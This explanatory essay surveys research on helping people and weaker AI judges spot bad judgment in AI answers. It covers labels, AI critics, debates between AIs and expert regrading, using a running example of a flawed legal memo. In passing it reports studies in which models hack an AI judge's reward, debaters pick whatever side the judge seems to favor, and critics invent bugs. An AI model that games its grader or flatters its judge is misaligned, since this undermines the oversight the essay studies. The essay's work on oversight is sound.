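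The content of the objection matters more. "Courts may see commercial leases differently" is too general to help much, because it would apply to almost any memo about a shop. A named case in which a court did see them differently is useful once Ms. Ortiz has read it. If the chatbot finds no such case, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because it may have searched badly both times.

### Labels, colors and warnings

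Software could label the judgments in an answer to make them easier to see. In the Ortiz memo, the sentence about what the court held would be labeled "from a source," and the advice to withhold the full rent would be labeled "inference." The labels would at least show her that the link to *Delgado* doesn't directly support the advice. But the software could mislabel a sentence, and a reader might take "from a source" to mean "true and relevant."

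Experiments on other labels give some reason to worry. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI help for people checking the facts in AI output. Help of any kind made people more accurate, but they relied on the AI assistant too much when they saw its labels, confidence and explanations. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. Evidence can often settle questions of fact, but it may settle less when the question is what to do.

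The colored underlines that Xu and colleagues gave storytellers had a similar drawback. People pointed at each yellow or red quotation about 3.2 times on average and at each green one 0.9 times, so the colors drew attention to likely errors. They also drew it away from quotations that matched their source but might have been misleading or out of date. One film producer trusted the AI more after seeing a score of 100%. The experiment didn't test whether people caught more errors.

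*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three other changes to a chatbot's advice. One added a fixed reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. Another highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also seemed to make them less likely to follow good advice. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and following good advice. None of the changes reliably helped with the estimates, and none significantly raised people's final scores on either task.

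People may stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer. Highlighting words in which a model has low confidence can miss errors of judgment, because the model's confidence can be high for every word of "She should withhold the full rent" whether or not the advice is good.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions within an answer. That could expose the problem in the answer about Brazil's population, but not an omission like the one in the Ortiz memo.

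### Grading judgment on its own

Developers and evaluators have more control than readers because they decide what counts as a good answer. Suppose one legal tool gets 95% of its citations and 65% of its advice right, and another gets 80% of each right. Averaging the scores gives both tools 80% and hides the difference in their advice. A law firm with a good citation checker should prefer the second tool, because software can repair many of its citation errors but can't repair the first tool's bad advice.

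Graders may also let citations influence their scores for reasoning. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers tended to treat the number of references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A developer could prevent this by hiding the citations from whoever grades the reasoning, but then the grader couldn't judge whether a memo relies on well-chosen cases. The developer could instead replace each citation with a neutral summary of what the court decided, when and about whom. This would take more work than deleting the references, because someone would have to read the cases to write the summaries.

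Hiding an answer's source doesn't always work either. The raters for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) couldn't see who or what had written the critiques they scored, but it was often obvious when a language model had written one.

Another option, like Verma's remedy for training, is to count citation points only if the judgment passes. An unreliable grader can still score bad advice above good advice. Suppose the grader passes 80% of sound advice and 60% of unsound advice, as in the earlier example. A memo with unsound advice and eight correct citations out of eight would average 0.60, while one with sound advice and five correct citations out of eight would average 0.50.

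Experts can help by writing the grading criteria. For legal memos, they could list the authorities a good answer should discuss, as Vals AI's lawyers did, along with the facts that would change the advice. A grader could then check the memo for a question about the lease. This works for omissions the experts anticipated, and they would have to update the list as the law changes.

Evaluators can also test the graders. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a design in which 12 experts scored teaching videos without help, then scored them again with an AI's ratings in view. The researchers had deliberately changed some of those ratings by at least two points. Comparing the two rounds can show whether experts abandon their own judgment. The researchers left out cases where the experts did not clearly agree, which makes the planted errors a fairer test but excludes the hardest judgments.

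### AI critics

A second AI can look for faults before a person decides. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI researchers trained to criticize code written by other models. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless, even though most of that data was unrelated to code. But they sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to change working code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

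Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model answered a coding or logic problem and defended its answer, and in some versions a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the critic recognized wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

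All of these problems had answers that a program could check, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to less clear-cut work. If it does, a critic would need to know more about leases than Ms. Ortiz did and make claims she could check in order to help her. She could check the objection that *Delgado* concerned an apartment, but not a prediction that a judge would probably rule against her.

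### Debates between AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Supporters of this method hope that a false argument will be harder to defend than to refute. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three rounds of at most 100 words each, so a debate took a few minutes to read.

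People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below 50% by chance, so even guessing would have raised its score. The final scores are a safer comparison, and they differ by only about 9 percentage points. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

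*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser for judging claims about COVID-19. Judges who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most. These claims also had known answers, although the judges disagreed strongly about them.

Debate might be especially useful for catching omissions, because an AI arguing for the landlord would have a reason to find the later case that was missing from the memo. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and less when everyone could see it. So part of its benefit may come from finding evidence.

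A persuasive debater can also mislead. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered 72.3% of the questions correctly before reading the debates and 47.5% afterwards. Larger models gave mixed results. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers had instructed the models to start with particular beliefs, so these figures may not describe how the models normally behave.

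*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied subjective questions, which are closer to the question of whether Ms. Ortiz should withhold her rent. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Models tended to choose the position that the judge seemed to favor, even when it differed from their own. Judges rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when the model argued against its own view. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment could measure which debater persuaded the judge but not whether the judge decided well.

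Developers can also use debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made models less likely to earn high scores from an AI judge without doing better work. The paper also notes that earlier debate training made models more accurate but worsened this problem, so the details of the method seem to matter.

### Having experts regrade a sample

None of these experiments shows that someone without expertise can reliably notice a missing authority, with or without help. Experts can at least some of the time, but their judgments take a long time to collect. The raters for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* needed about 5 to 15 minutes to score one critique of a short argument. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 scores would take about 167 hours, not counting time spent on disagreements.

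A developer can save time by having specialists regrade only a random sample. If they spend 40 minutes on each of 100 legal memos, or 67 hours in total, and find bad advice in 30, the true share of similar memos with bad advice is probably between 21% and 39%. Halving that margin of error would take 400 memos and 267 hours. The margin accounts for chance in which memos were sampled, but not for the specialists' mistakes, so a second specialist who hasn't seen the first one's grades should also grade some of the memos.

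The sample has to be random, because a developer that regrades only the memos users complained about will miss the bad advice that nobody noticed. The specialists should also grade the advice before they learn whether the citations passed, so that a clean set of citations doesn't influence them.

From a result of 30%, Ms. Ortiz would learn that she should be careful, but not whether her own memo was one of the bad ones. She would still need someone who knows commercial leases. If she has worked back from the memo's conclusion, she can bring that person her lease and ask only whether *Delgado* covers shops, which should cost much less than a full review.
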